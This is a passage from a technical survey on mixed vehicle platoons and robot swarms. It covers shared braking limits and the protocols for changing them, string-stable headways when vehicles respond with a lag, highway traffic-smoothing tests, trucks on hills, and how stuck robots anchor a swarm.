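| Order in the simulation: 9, 5.5, 10, 6, 5 | 34.7 m | 68.6 m |
| The same order, with no vehicle braking harder than the one ahead: 9, 5.5, 5.5, 5.5, 5 | 34.7 m | 47.8 m |
| Any order, with a common limit of 5 | 62.5 m | 20.0 m |

With the weakest vehicle first, every follower can brake harder than the vehicle ahead, so the platoon is very short. But the vehicle that takes longest to stop must then stop for every obstacle on the road, and it needs 62.5 metres to do so, the same as under the common limit. Massera and colleagues describe this as a trade-off between short gaps and protection against outside incidents.

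The calculated gaps of 0.4 to 1.8 metres in this order are also too short to use at motorway speed, because they leave no margin for measurement errors or for brakes that perform worse than expected. *Cooperative Adaptive Cruise Control with Constant Distance Gaps for Retrofitted Legacy Vehicles* kept real cars less than 3 metres apart, but at low speeds, as they pulled away from traffic lights.

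Putting the weakest vehicle last preserves the front vehicle's short stopping distance but requires long gaps. The order in the simulation needs even more room because it alternates strong and weak vehicles. A weak vehicle needs a long gap behind a strong one, and a strong vehicle behind a weak one can't recover much of that distance because its gap can't shrink below zero.

Partial throttling, in which no vehicle brakes harder than the one ahead, reduces this drawback. The gaps shrink by about 21 metres in total, and the front vehicle still stops in 34.7 metres. The strong car in the middle gives up braking ability that it doesn't need while following a weaker truck but would need if another vehicle cut in front of it.

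The order of vehicles in a platoon is often constrained. *Vehicle Platooning* (2026), a study of how to sequence vehicles, considers limits on how far each vehicle may move within the line, because radio links and safety restrict reordering on the road. *Concept framework for the safety assessment of platooning trucks* (Op den Camp and van de Sluis, 2020) explains that in ENSEMBLE, an EU project on platoons of trucks from different makers, a new truck can join only at the rear. The truck with the weakest brakes may therefore end up anywhere in the line, but its position doesn't affect the gaps if all the trucks share a common braking limit.

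### Finding the weakest limit

The vehicles can find the weakest limit without a central computer. *Resilience in Platoons of Cooperative Heterogeneous Vehicles* (Liu, Mair and colleagues, 2023) describes a method in which each vehicle starts with its own limit as its estimate of the weakest one. It exchanges estimates with its neighbours and moves its own towards any weaker value it receives. If radio links connect all the vehicles, directly or through others, every estimate reaches the weakest limit in finite time. The front vehicle then stays within that limit so that the others can follow it.

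Liu and colleagues simulated six vehicles whose acceleration and braking limits ranged from 0.325 to 0.45 m/s². When the front vehicle used its full 0.425 m/s², four of the five followers could not match it, and two vehicles collided after about 110 seconds. When all six used the common limits, they stayed in formation but at a lower speed. Limits this low represent gentle driving, so the experiment is evidence about routine speed changes, not emergency stops.

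For emergencies, they added a stopping check like the one in Mair and Althoff's protocol and tested it in a platoon with time gaps of only 0.3 seconds. (A time gap is the time a vehicle needs to cover the distance to the vehicle ahead.) When the front vehicle braked hard, the check prevented a crash that happened without it.

### Changing the limit safely

A common limit is most dangerous while it is changing, because a vehicle might start to brake harder before the one behind has made room. Mair and Althoff's protocol prevents this. Two neighbouring vehicles first confirm to each other that they follow the protocol, and the one ahead sends its data to the one behind. Until then, the follower must assume the vehicle ahead can brake at 12 m/s². By the gap formula, the 5 m/s² truck needs 41 metres behind such a vehicle, but only 15 metres, without any throttling, behind a truck that has reported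 a limit of 6 m/s².

A change of limit then goes through these steps.

1. The method for reaching agreement proposes a new limit for a vehicle.
2. If the new limit is softer than the old one, the vehicle calculates whether it could still stop behind the vehicle ahead. If it could, it adopts the new limit and reports it to the vehicle behind. Otherwise it keeps the old limit and drops back until the new one is safe.
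3. If the new limit is harder, the vehicle behind might need more room. The vehicle therefore keeps its old limit and sends the vehicle behind a request for confirmation.
4. The vehicle behind calculates whether it could stop if the vehicle ahead braked at the harder limit. If it could not, it drops back until it could, and then sends the confirmation.
5. When the confirmation arrives, the vehicle ahead adopts the harder limit.

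The vehicle behind always keeps a gap long enough to stop safely if the vehicle ahead brakes as hard as it is allowed to. This keeps the platoon safe even when messages are lost. If a request or a confirmation is lost, the vehicle ahead keeps its softer braking limit. If the report of a softer limit is lost, the vehicle behind keeps a longer gap than it needs. The vehicle behind also repeats its latest confirmation at every planning step, so losing one only delays the change to a harder limit.

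Old messages could still cause an accident. Suppose a vehicle requests a braking limit of 7 m/s², then changes its proposal to 5 m/s², and the vehicle behind closes up. If a late confirmation of the first request then arrived, the vehicle ahead might brake at 7 m/s² with too little room behind it. The protocol therefore timestamps every message, and a vehicle that has switched to a softer proposal ignores confirmations of its earlier, harder ones. Mair and Althoff proved that changes of limit remain safe even if messages arrive late, out of order or not at all.

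The agreement method, which came from Liu and colleagues, can only make the platoon's common braking limit softer. When the 5 m/s² truck left the simulated platoon, the remaining vehicles would therefore have kept its limit, so Mair and Althoff added a reset that let them agree on a harder one. When the front car braked fully at 80 seconds, no vehicles collided.

However, excluding the truck shortened the front vehicle's stopping distance only from 62.5 to 56.8 metres, because the weakest remaining truck had a braking limit of 5.5 m/s². All three trucks would have to leave to reduce it to 34.7 metres, the stopping distance of the 9 m/s² car.

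### Estimating how hard a truck can brake

These calculations depend on the vehicles reporting their braking limits accurately. In the ENSEMBLE design that Op den Camp and van de Sluis describe, following trucks send information such as their weight and braking capacity forward, and the front truck brakes no harder than the least capable truck can. A truck's limit is the deceleration it can reach with its current load, so a truck with good brakes may still have the lowest limit if it carries a heavy load.

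*Final Version Functional specification for white-label truck* (Mascalchi, Willemsen and colleagues, 2022) describes two versions of the ENSEMBLE system. The project tested one on trucks of seven brands, with a driver in every truck and time gaps of around 1.5 seconds. The other, which exists only as a design, has no drivers in the following trucks and allows time gaps as short as 0.3 seconds. It requires each truck to estimate its current braking performance and share the estimate by radio. According to the specification, no available sensor or algorithm could make this estimate reliably.

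Mascalchi and colleagues showed how much the estimate matters by simulating emergency stops from 90 km/h behind a truck that braked at 8 m/s². A follower with equally good brakes needed a time gap of 0.3 seconds, or 7.5 metres. A follower that could reach only 5 m/s², the legal minimum in a brake test on a dry road, needed 1.2 seconds, or 30 metres. At 2 m/s², it needed 5 seconds, or 125 metres.

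The gap formula with a delay of 0.2 seconds reproduces these results, after subtracting the 1 to 3 metres that remained between the trucks when they stopped. But the specification's gaps are too short for designers to use with followers that brake at 1.5 m/s² or less. At 1 m/s², the specification gives a gap of 230 metres, while the formula gives 278. The shortfall is consistent with the simulation ending after about 15 seconds, before the truck had stopped.

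According to Mascalchi and colleagues, a 40-tonne truck travelling at 80 km/h on a wet road can need up to 25 metres more to stop with tyres from the worst wet-grip class than with tyres from the best. Worn tread, wrong tyre pressure and overheated brakes also reduce braking. A following truck's brakes may run hotter in a platoon because they get less cooling air. A truck can directly measure some of the factors that affect its braking, such as its load and brake temperature.

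Road grip is harder to measure because a truck's anti-lock system can estimate the maximum available grip only when the wheels begin to slip. By then the truck is already braking as hard as it can. It can still warn other vehicles by radio, but a platoon needs the warning early. Mascalchi and colleagues calculated that a three-truck platoon at 80 km/h needs about 40 seconds to lengthen its gaps by 10 metres in a coordinated way, so the warning must arrive roughly 900 metres before the slippery stretch.

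Even a small error in a truck's reported braking limit is serious at short gaps. If a truck reports that it can brake at 5 m/s² but can reach only 4.5, it needs another 7 metres to stop, which is more than the 5-metre gap under the common limit. A truck should underestimate its brakes when it calculates its own stopping distance, but the truck behind should assume the truck ahead will brake as hard as it plausibly can. Under a common limit, the following truck doesn't need this estimate, because the truck ahead has agreed not to exceed a known value. Each truck then needs to establish only that it can reach that value.

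Some recent designs use a level of braking that every vehicle is sure to reach. *Safe Platooning under Input Constraints with Link-Wise Velocity String Stability* (2026) starts from this guaranteed minimum and subtracts the effects of the steepest slope and the worst disturbance. It leaves out rolling friction, which helps braking but vanishes as a vehicle comes to a halt. On the steepest descent in Mair and Althoff's simulations, about 6%, gravity alone would reduce the 5 m/s² truck's braking to 4.4 m/s² and lengthen its stopping distance from 62.5 to about 71 metres.

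Hammerl and colleagues' controller also uses one guaranteed braking value for all trucks. When a follower is faster than the truck ahead, the controller adds a margin to the gap equal to the square of the speed difference divided by twice that value. For a truck at 25 m/s behind one at 20 m/s, with guaranteed braking of 5 m/s², the margin is 2.5 metres. But if both trucks brake at 5 m/s², their stopping distances differ by 22.5 metres, so the rest of the required gap, a fixed distance plus a minimum time gap, would have to cover the other 20 metres. A designer who adopts this rule should therefore check the whole gap against the stopping-distance formula.

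### Braking when the gaps are too short

Gaps can become too short when a vehicle cuts in or the road turns slippery, and braking as hard as possible is then not always safest. For example, a truck leads a car and a second truck, all driving at 25 m/s with gaps of 10 metres. The trucks can brake at up to 5 m/s² and the car at up to 10 m/s². Both followers start to brake 0.2 seconds after the front truck. If the car brakes fully, it stops far behind the front truck, but the rear truck runs into it. If the car brakes at 5 m/s², it stops 5 metres behind the front truck, and the rear truck stops 10 metres behind the car.

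Wang, Sidorenko and Thunberg (2025), in *How to Brake?*, studied this choice for the middle of three vehicles. The vehicles share their braking limits, speeds and positions by radio. The front and rear vehicles brake fully, while the middle one follows a braking pattern learned by trial and error in simulation. Training penalises abrupt changes in braking and the total harm from collisions, which depends on the vehicles' masses and the square of their speed difference at impact. Minimising total harm can mean more harm to the middle vehicle and less to the others.

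Wang and colleagues compared the learned pattern with an earlier method that calculates one constant deceleration for the middle vehicle. The learned pattern reduced total harm, and at some gaps it avoided collisions that the earlier method did not. Because a learned pattern comes with no guarantee of its own, they then combined the two methods. The combination was more reliable than the learned pattern alone and did better than the constant deceleration alone. The middle vehicle chooses its braking from the limits its neighbours report, so a truck that overstates its braking ability could still cause a collision.

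The warning also has to reach the right vehicles, whichever one brakes first. *Including Follower Dynamics in Beaconing for Platooning Safety* (2025) tested two rules for when vehicles send radio updates. In the simulation, the first followers in one lane braked to a stop at 6 m/s² while their leaders did not brake. Under the rule that considered only the leader's braking, vehicles crashed in both light and heavy traffic. Under the rule that also covered followers, with a target gap of 5 metres, vehicles stayed more than 4 metres apart in light traffic and came within about 3 metres of each other at the closest in heavy traffic.

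## Slow-reacting and underpowered vehicles in a platoon

A vehicle with good brakes can still limit a platoon if it is slow to carry out commands or too weak to keep up on a hill. Slow reactions matter even in gentle driving. If the front vehicle slows from 25 to 24 m/s and then speeds up again, a follower that responds late gets too close, brakes harder and drops to 23.8 m/s. If every follower enlarges the dip by a fifth, the tenth slows by about 6 m/s. A platoon is string stable if disturbances do not grow from one vehicle to the next.

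Most platoon controllers aim for a gap of d + hv, where d is the gap at standstill, h is the time headway and v is the follower's speed. When the platoon slows down, the target gap shrinks, so a follower can absorb part of the disturbance by moving closer instead of braking harder. A longer headway leaves more room for this but takes up more road.

### The shortest string-stable headway

Darbha, Konduri and Pagilla (2018), in *Benefits of V2V Communication for Autonomous and Connected Vehicles*, calculated how short the headway can be when engines and brakes respond late. In their model, the acceleration a approaches the commanded value u according to τ(da/dt) + a = u, where τ is the actuation lag, the time a vehicle needs to reach about 63% of a sudden command. Designers rarely know τ exactly, so they required string stability for every lag up to a maximum τ₀.

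A follower without radio measures its gap to the vehicle ahead and the difference in their speeds, and needs a headway of at least 2τ₀. If it also receives the acceleration of the vehicle ahead and adds k_a times that value to its own command, the minimum headway falls to 2τ₀/(1 + k_a).

The bound comes from two conflicting requirements. Let k_p be the strength of the follower's response to gap errors and k_v the strength of its response to speed differences. The follower then multiplies a fluctuation of frequency ω by the size of

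H(s) = (k_a s² + k_v s + k_p) / (τs³ + s² + γs + k_p),

with s = jω and γ = k_v + hk_p. To avoid amplifying slow fluctuations, γ must exceed (1 − k_a)/h. To avoid amplifying fast ones, it is enough to keep γ below (1 − k_a²)/(2τ). Both are possible only if h is greater than 2τ/(1 + k_a). In other words, the follower must respond strongly enough to settle slow disturbances, but not so strongly that its lag makes it overshoot. The proof also covers larger values of γ, and they allow no shorter headway.

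This result assumes that all vehicles are identical, that their engines and brakes never reach their limits, and that radio messages arrive without delay. The gain k_a must be below 1, so the headway can approach τ₀ but not reach it. τ₀ is the upper limit on one uncertain lag that all the vehicles share, not the lag of the slowest member in a mixed group. The bound does not cover emergency stops, so a designer has to compare it with the gap needed for braking and use the longer one.

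### What one slow vehicle costs

The formula for H still works for a mixed platoon if applied to each follower's speed. How a follower passes on a speed change depends on its own lag, headway and gains, not on the lag of the vehicle ahead. A slow-reacting truck therefore needs a longer gap in front of it, but the vehicle behind it does not.

The table shows the effect of one slow-reacting following truck on a platoon of five travelling at 25 m/s. The truck has a lag of 0.5 seconds, and the other vehicles have lags of 0.2 seconds. The table leaves out standstill distances.

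| | Without radio | With radio, k_a = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Headway of the slow truck | 1.0 s (25 m) | 0.67 s (16.7 m) |
| Headway of each other follower | 0.4 s (10 m) | 0.27 s (6.7 m) |
| Four gaps together, if no vehicle were slow | 40 m | 26.7 m |
| Four gaps together, if only the truck's gap is longer | 55 m | 36.7 m |
| Four gaps together, if every gap suits the truck | 100 m | 66.7 m |

Without radio, the slow truck lengthens the platoon by 15 metres if the designer adjusts only its gap, and by 60 metres if the designer applies its headway to every vehicle. The second choice constrains the whole group because of one member's weakness, without improving string stability. If the truck led the platoon, it would need no gap, but the whole platoon would depend on its slow response to obstacles.

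*Platooning of Heterogeneous Vehicles with Actuation Delays* (de Haan, Redi and colleagues, 2024) presents a controller for mixed platoons in which each vehicle has its own headway and needs no data about the engine or brakes of the one ahead. Each vehicle compensates for its own delay by using the commands it has already sent to predict its state when the next command takes effect. In a test with two full-size vehicles, the follower had a delay of 0.15 seconds and corrected a gap error much as the theory predicted, until its electric motor failed to brake as commanded at walking pace. The prediction does not cover what the vehicle ahead will do during that delay, and the paper leaves string stability to later work.

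### Delays, and ways to shorten the headway

A vehicle with a lag starts responding at once but builds up slowly, while one with a pure delay does nothing at first and then applies the full command. Ma, Pagilla and Darbha (2025), in *Parasitic Actuation Lag Limits the Minimum Employable Time Headway*, obtained the same two formulas for pure delays of up to τ₀. For a delay of 0.5 seconds and k_a = 0.5, the formula gives a headway of 0.667 seconds, and they found settings that kept a platoon string stable at 0.7 seconds. The theorem proves that headways longer than the formula's value can work, but it does not rule out shorter ones, despite the word "minimum" in the title.

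Late radio messages reduce the benefit of sharing accelerations. *Benefits of V2V communication in connected and autonomous vehicles* (Ma, Pagilla and Darbha, 2024) gives the sufficient headway under a message delay ℓ as 2(τ₀ + k_a ℓ)/(1 + k_a), as long as this is more than ℓ/2. With ℓ = 0.1 seconds, the slow truck's gap grows from 16.7 to 18.3 metres. If the delay equals the lag τ₀, the headway returns to 2τ₀ and sharing accelerations no longer helps. Vehicles that respond quickly lose the benefit at shorter delays, so fast radio matters most to them.

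A slow-reacting truck can shorten its headway by using more information. Darbha and colleagues found that a headway close to τ₀/2, or about 6 metres in the example, is enough if the truck receives positions, speeds and accelerations from three vehicles ahead. A truck can also feed its own measured acceleration back into its controller, which makes it respond as if its lag were shorter. But if this feedback is too strong, effects that the simple lag model leaves out can make the truck unstable.

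These bounds apply to particular controllers. *A Cooperative Implementation of Mesh Stability in Vehicular Platoons* (2026) gives each vehicle different control settings and proves string stability with constant gaps despite a lag, which identical settings could not achieve. *Safe Platooning under Input Constraints with Link-Wise Velocity String Stability* simulates a mixed platoon with a headway too short for the paper's proof to cover. The vehicles did not collide in two minutes of stop-and-go driving, but the smallest gap was 30 centimetres, which leaves almost no margin for error on a real road.

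A platoon can also tolerate some growth in disturbances if it limits its number of vehicles. If each follower amplifies a fluctuation by 5%, ten followers enlarge it by 63% and twenty by 165%. In *Cooperative Adaptive Cruise Control with Constant Distance Gaps for Retrofitted Legacy Vehicles*, each car adds one to the count it receives from the car ahead and passes the new count to the car behind. The first car whose count exceeds the limit switches to a time headway, which splits the platoon.

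### Damping what another vehicle amplifies

String stability is a weakest-link condition, because a single vehicle that amplifies disturbances violates it. Head-to-tail string stability is looser, because it compares only the last vehicle's speed fluctuation with the first one's. Each vehicle multiplies the fluctuation by its own factor, so the product of all the factors must not exceed 1 at any frequency. Three vehicles with a factor of 1.2 turn a fluctuation of 1 m/s into one of 1.73 m/s. If a fourth vehicle halves it to 0.86 m/s, the group meets the criterion.

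The order of the vehicles affects how large the speed swing becomes along the platoon, but not this product. With the damping vehicle last, the swing reaches 1.73 m/s before it shrinks. If that vehicle is directly behind the source instead, the swing falls to 0.5 m/s and then grows to at most 0.86 m/s. A vehicle that damps well should therefore drive ahead of those that amplify, although it cannot reduce a disturbance that starts behind it.

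*A Hybrid Vehicle Platoon for Connected and Automated Vehicles* (Zheng, Xu and colleagues, 2021) describes a simulated platoon in which only the leading vehicle keeps a time headway to the traffic ahead, while the others follow at constant distances. This platoon performed better than one with constant distances throughout.

The same idea applies to human drivers, who react late and tend to amplify disturbances. According to *Leading Cruise Control in Mixed Traffic Flow* (2020), a disturbance grows if an automated car drives as they do, but a car with suitable settings can make the line head-to-tail stable, meaning that the disturbance is smaller at the last vehicle than at the first. A wider range of settings works if the car also responds to the vehicle behind it.

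How many drivers one automated car can compensate for depends on how slowly they react and how much they differ. *Leveraging vehicle connectivity and autonomy to stabilize flow in mixed traffic conditions* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2020) cites an earlier estimate that traffic becomes stable if 6% of vehicles, or about one in 17, are automated. That estimate assumed that drivers were identical and reacted instantly. When Li and colleagues included reaction times and differences between drivers, one automated car could stabilise fewer drivers.

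### One automated car on a ring road

In *Dissipation of stop-and-go waves via control of autonomous vehicles*, Stern, Cui and colleagues (2017) tested this kind of compensation with 21 or 22 cars on a 260-metre circular track. They told the drivers to follow the car ahead and close any widening gap. Stop-and-go waves appeared within one to three minutes, without any obstacle or lane change. One car then began to drive at a steady speed close to the traffic's average, slowing only when safety required it. It let a gap open when the car ahead sped up and let it shrink when the car ahead slowed.

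The table compares the first period with a wave with the best period under control in each of the three runs.

| How the controlled car drove | Standard deviation of speeds (m/s) | Fuel (litres per 100 km) | Hard braking (events per vehicle and km) | Vehicles per hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Automated, with a speed set from outside | 3.31 to 0.64 | 24.6 to 14.1 | 8.58 to 0.12 | 1,827 to 2,085 |
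| Trained human driver, with a speed set from outside | 2.36 to 1.19 | 21.8 to 17.0 | 9.50 to 2.27 | 1,828 to 2,008 |
| Automated, with a speed it estimated itself | 3.85 to 1.74 | 29.0 to 20.9 | 9.66 to 2.47 | 1,755 to 1,711 |

In the first run, the average speed of all the cars rose from 6.3 to 7.2 m/s, although the controlled car often drove more slowly than its gap allowed. The gains depended on choosing the right speed. The wave almost vanished at 7.5 m/s, but it returned when the researchers raised the setting to 8 m/s and the car drove faster than the traffic could. It also returned after a human driver took over again.

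Choosing the best period makes the method look better, and there was only one run of each kind. In the run that needed no outside help, fuel use fell, but 2.5% fewer vehicles passed per hour. A ring road also favours the controlled car because a wave keeps coming back to it, whereas on a motorway a wave passes the car once and continues through the traffic behind. Drivers on a single lane also cannot move into the gap the controlled car leaves.

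### The highway test

In November 2022, the CIRCLES research consortium put 100 automated vehicles into rush-hour traffic on Interstate 24 near Nashville. *Control of multi-agent systems* (2023) calls it the largest experiment of its kind on an open highway. The organisers expected automated vehicles to make up 1% to 3% of the traffic, well below the 6% in the earlier estimate.

*Traffic smoothing using explicit local controllers* (Hayat, Alanqary and colleagues, 2023) analysed one of these cars as it passed through one wave on 16 November. At each moment, the car's controller calculated three accelerations: one that kept the car safe if the vehicle ahead braked hard, one that brought it to a target speed, and one that anticipated the vehicle ahead. It used the lowest. Roadside cameras tracked the surrounding vehicles.

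The variance of speeds was 19.6 m²/s² among vehicles up to 1,400 metres ahead of the car and 9.4 m²/s² among those up to 400 metres behind it, a reduction of 52%. This is equivalent to a 31% reduction in standard deviation, the measure Stern and colleagues used, compared with 81% in their best run.

The effect faded with distance, and oscillations reappeared about 600 metres behind the car. Over the first 1,000 metres behind it, the variance was 22% lower than in front, but over the first 1,400 metres it was 5% higher. This would be expected if human drivers amplify small disturbances again once the smoothing car is far ahead. It suggests that smoothing cars need to be spaced a few hundred metres apart in each lane to keep traffic smooth.

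The comparison has no true control, since the vehicles ahead and behind met the wave at different places and times. Hayat and colleagues found that oscillations continued in another lane without an automated car, which makes coincidence less likely. But a test of one car in one wave cannot establish how much fuel or time the whole fleet saved. Vanderbilt University's *AI-powered cruise control system may pave the way to fuel efficiency* stated that a single car could influence up to 20 others, before the consortium had analysed the data. *Traffic Smoothing Controllers for Autonomous Vehicles Using Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2024) reports that a learned controller developed for the same road saved a notable amount of fuel even when a small share of vehicles were automated.

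### Trucks that cannot keep up on hills

Damping cannot help a truck that lacks the power to climb at the platoon's speed. A 40-tonne truck climbing a 4% slope at 22 m/s needs 345 kilowatts just to lift its weight. A 400-horsepower engine delivers 298 kilowatts, so the truck could climb at no more than 19 m/s even without air drag or rolling resistance. A 20-tonne truck with the same engine needs only 173 kilowatts to lift its weight at 22 m/s, which leaves enough power to overcome drag and rolling resistance and hold that speed.

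If the lighter truck slows to 19 m/s, both lose about 7 seconds per kilometre of climb. If it drives ahead instead, the gap grows by about 160 metres per kilometre. To close that gap after a one-kilometre climb, the heavy truck would have to drive at 23.6 m/s for another 2.3 kilometres while the lighter truck drives at 22 m/s. If the lighter truck waits, it loses the time it gained. Splitting the platoon therefore makes most sense before a long climb, or where the trucks would soon separate anyway.

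Hills can reduce the fuel savings from platooning even when the trucks are nearly equal. *Cooperative look-ahead control for fuel-efficient and safe heavy-duty vehicle platooning* (Turri, Besselink and Johansson, 2015) examines a road test of three trucks weighing 37.5 to 39.5 tonnes on 45 kilometres of Swedish highway. On 23% of the route, the slope was too steep for a typical truck to hold 22 m/s without braking or exceeding its engine's power. The two followers saved 4.1% and 6.5% of their fuel over the whole route, but on one hilly stretch the second truck used 4% more than it would have alone.

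This was partly because of the second truck's position. It met less air resistance than the first, so it rolled downhill faster, came too close and had to brake. On a climb, a gear change helped to open a gap, and the truck then caught up so quickly that it had to brake hard. Its controller reacted only to the current gap and could not prepare for the slope ahead.

Turri and colleagues therefore proposed a controller with two layers. The upper layer uses the slopes and speed limits ahead to calculate the speed at each point of the road that saves the most fuel for the platoon as a whole, without exceeding what any truck can do. The lower layer makes each truck follow this speed profile at a safe distance. They proved that the trucks would not collide even if a human driver took control of one. In simulations, followers used up to 12% less fuel than with standard platoon controllers. The platoon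 must still adjust its speed to suit its weakest climber, but planning ahead saves the fuel that trucks would otherwise waste by speeding up to close a gap and then having to brake.

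## Slow and half-working robots in a swarm

A robot swarm has no fixed order, and each robot reacts to whichever others are nearby, so a weak one can hold back neighbours on every side. In a platoon, a slow truck mainly affects the vehicles behind it, because each vehicle follows the one ahead.

Engineers nevertheless expected swarms to keep working despite the loss of a member. Their reasoning holds for robots that drop out completely, but not for partial failures. As Winfield and Nembrini explain, a swarm has no leader or central computer whose failure would stop everything. Its robots are simple, so little in them can break, and there are usually more of them than the task needs.

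### How a stuck robot anchors the others

Winfield and Nembrini analysed a swarm of radio-linked robots that gathers round a beacon, as marine robots might one day surround an oil spill. They considered six faults, including motor failure and a complete loss of power, and worked out how each would affect five behaviours, such as staying together and avoiding obstacles. Of the 30 combinations, 15 had no effect on the swarm and nine had a minor one. The other six were serious because a robot that could no longer travel but still transmitted would hold the swarm in place. The motors are probably the part most likely to fail, so this problem may be more common than six combinations in 30 would imply.

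The anchoring comes from the rule that keeps the swarm together. Each robot regularly broadcasts its identity and a list of its neighbours. When it loses contact with a neighbour, it counts how many of its remaining neighbours can still hear the lost one. If the count is at or below a threshold, usually two or three, the robot turns round, because it is probably leaving the swarm.

A robot with dead motors keeps broadcasting. As the swarm moves off, its neighbours lose contact with it and turn back, which holds back the robots around them. The healthy robots follow the rule correctly, but the rule makes them respond the same way whether they are leaving the swarm or only leaving one stuck robot behind. A robot without power, by contrast, sends nothing, so it soon disappears from every list of neighbours.

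A dead robot is harmless only if the others stop treating it as a neighbour. Shefi, Ayali and Kaminka (2025), in *Bugs with Features*, simulated swarms of small robots that see one another with cameras. Each robot tries to stay 10 centimetres from every neighbour in view. It moves towards a neighbour r metres away with strength (r − 0.10)/r², or away from it if this value is negative. A stopped robot, whether or not it has power, attracts the others as strongly as a moving one at the same distance, so healthy robots cluster round it.

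### The light-seeking experiment

Bjerknes and Winfield's ten robots use light instead of radio to stay together as they move towards an infrared beacon. Each robot flashes, and one that has not had to avoid anything for 2.5 seconds turns towards the centre of the flashes around it. Each robot can sense only whether the beacon's light reaches it, so none can find the beacon's direction alone. Robots in the light keep slightly further from the others than robots in the shade do, which makes the whole group drift towards the beacon at about 12 centimetres a minute.

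Bjerknes and Winfield distinguished three faults. A robot might fail completely, lose its infrared sensors and wander off, or lose only its motors. They timed how long the swarm took to get clear of robots that had failed completely and robots that had lost only their motors, running each case ten times.

| Fault | Mean time to get clear | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| None (time to cover the same distance) | 328 s | 174 s |
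| One robot dead | 387 s | 132 s |
| Two robots dead | 453 s | 172 s |
| One robot with dead motors | 879 s | 417 s |
| Two robots with dead motors | 1,279 s, but only 6 of 10 runs reached the beacon | not given |

One dead robot added 59 seconds, which could be due to chance in ten runs. One robot with dead motors added 551 seconds, almost four times the standard error of the difference. The mean for two such robots understates the harm because it excludes swarms that never got clear.

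A stuck robot can also cause the swarm to lose healthy members. Some healthy robots kept orbiting the stuck one when the others escaped, and with two stuck robots, as many as three healthy ones stayed behind.

### Why a larger swarm can be less reliable

Bjerknes and Winfield first treated the swarm as a k-out-of-n system that needs at least five working robots. They assumed a robot runs for eight hours on average before it fails, a figure from a two-year record of 13 robots. In this model, the reliability of a ten-robot swarm starts to fall rapidly after about 100 minutes, and adding robots improves reliability by providing spares.

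The result changes once the model includes the time needed to break free. A swarm of N robots has a diameter proportional to √N, and its speed is proportional to 1/√N. To leave a failed robot behind, it has to move half its diameter on average, so the time it takes is proportional to N. Ten robots took 879 seconds, which gives

time to break free = 87.9 × N seconds.

More robots can fail during this time. Bjerknes and Winfield assumed that the swarm copes as long as 90% of its robots work, because a swarm of ten always escaped from one stuck robot but not always from two. Reliability is then the probability that at least 90% of the robots are still working when the swarm should have broken free. The table applies their formula to four swarm sizes.

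| Robots | Time to break free | Robots expected to fail in that time | Reliability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 15 min | 3% | 0.97 |
| 20 | 29 min | 6% | 0.89 |
| 40 | 59 min | 11% | 0.51 |
| 60 | 88 min | 17% | 0.11 |

A swarm of any size can tolerate the failure of 10% of its robots, but the share expected to fail grows with the size of the swarm and passes 10% at about 35 robots. More reliable robots would raise that number. If they ran for 24 hours between failures instead of eight, a swarm of 70 would be about as reliable as a swarm of 20 is now.

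The exact limit is uncertain because all the measurements of breaking free come from ten robots. The model also treats every failure as a motor failure. If only a third of failures left a robot stuck and flashing, and the rest did no harm, the limit would be as high as with 24-hour robots.

Shefi and colleagues found the same tendency with a different method of sensing. In their simulated swarms of 25 to 60 robots, larger swarms lost their common direction more easily than smaller ones with the same percentage of stuck robots. Millard (2016) also notes in *Exogenous Fault Detection in Swarm Robotic Systems* that adding robots does not solve the problems that partial failures cause.

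Some fault tests leave out the anchoring effect. *Physics-Informed Modeling and Control of Emergent Behaviors in Robot Swarms* (2026) tested foraging, navigation, and search and rescue with failed robots that took no further part in the task, which measures only how well a swarm tolerates missing robots.

### Decide whether the task ties the robots together

A designer can start by asking whether one robot could do the job alone. Bjerknes and Winfield call such a job parallel work, and they call a job team work if the result depends on robots interacting. Foraging is usually parallel work, while keeping a formation, relaying messages and carrying a heavy object are team work. If four robots carry a 20-kilogram load, each supports 5 kilograms. If one stops lifting, the other three support about 6.7 kilograms each. If its wheels also lock, they have to drag it.

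*Anticipating Degradation* compared loosely and closely tied versions of a foraging job in which simulated robots collected items from three places and took them to a base. In the loosely tied version, each robot knew its own position. In the closely tied version, a robot could move only while a chain of robots linked it to the base. The arena was either open or divided by three 2-metre-wide corridors. The table gives the median number of items that each healthy robot in a swarm of ten collected in 15 minutes.

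| Arena and method | No faults | Four robots with failing motors | Four robots with failing sensors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open, own position known | 10 | 9 | 11 |
| Open, linked by relay | 10 | 10 | 8 |
| Corridors, own position known | 6 | 8 | 5 |
| Corridors, linked by relay | 4 | 1 | 0 |

In the open arena, the robots with failing motors collected only one item each, but the other robots were hardly affected. Failing sensors did little harm when robots had data on their own positions, because a robot could avoid collisions until its sensor range had fallen almost to zero. In a relay, a robot with a short range could strand every robot that depended on it. The medians come from ten runs, so differences of one item mean little.

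When breakdowns eased traffic in the corridors, the healthy robots collected eight items each instead of six. The swarm still collected fewer items in total. Ten healthy robots collecting six items each bring in about 60, while six healthy robots collecting eight each and four faulty ones collecting one each bring in about 52.

Differences in speed can even be useful in parallel work. *A Classification of Heterogeneity in Uncrewed Vehicle Swarms* (2026) describes a simulated area-coverage task in which, when some robots were faster, they reached distant parts sooner and the swarm finished more quickly. The slow robots did not have to keep up, so slowing the fast ones would only have delayed the work.

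### Detect the robot that cannot keep up

The simplest fault detectors check whether a robot is still signalling. In IRIDIA's *From Fireflies to Fault Tolerant Swarms of Robots*, robots flash their lights in synchrony with their neighbours, as some fireflies do, and treat a robot that stops flashing as failed. This detects robots that have shut down, but a robot whose motors have failed can still flash, so the others have to check its movement to detect the fault.

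In Millard's approach, robots detect faults by simulating how a healthy neighbour would behave and comparing this with what the neighbour actually does. The detector in *Anticipating Degradation* instead compares each robot's speed, turning and power use with those of the others, and flags patterns that are unusual in the swarm. It needs at least five robots to work reliably, and a fault that most of them shared would look normal.

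Stuck robots are harder to detect by camera because the observer is also moving. A stuck robot seems to move as the observer drives past, and a healthy one driving alongside seems to stand still. Shefi and colleagues borrowed a solution from locusts, which alternate between walking and pausing. Their robots stop for about 0.6 seconds to watch their neighbours, then drive for one to two seconds. If a neighbour does not move at all while the observer is watching, the observer treats it as possibly stuck, ignoring it if it is more than 10 centimetres away and avoiding it if it is closer.

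They also tested this method on robots that were slow but not stuck, reducing eight robots in a swarm of 40 to 30% of normal speed. Healthy robots could reach 3.5 centimetres a second and slowed ones just over 1, so a robot was suspected of being faulty if it moved slower than 1.25. With pauses, the swarm settled on a common direction sooner and kept to it more closely than without them.

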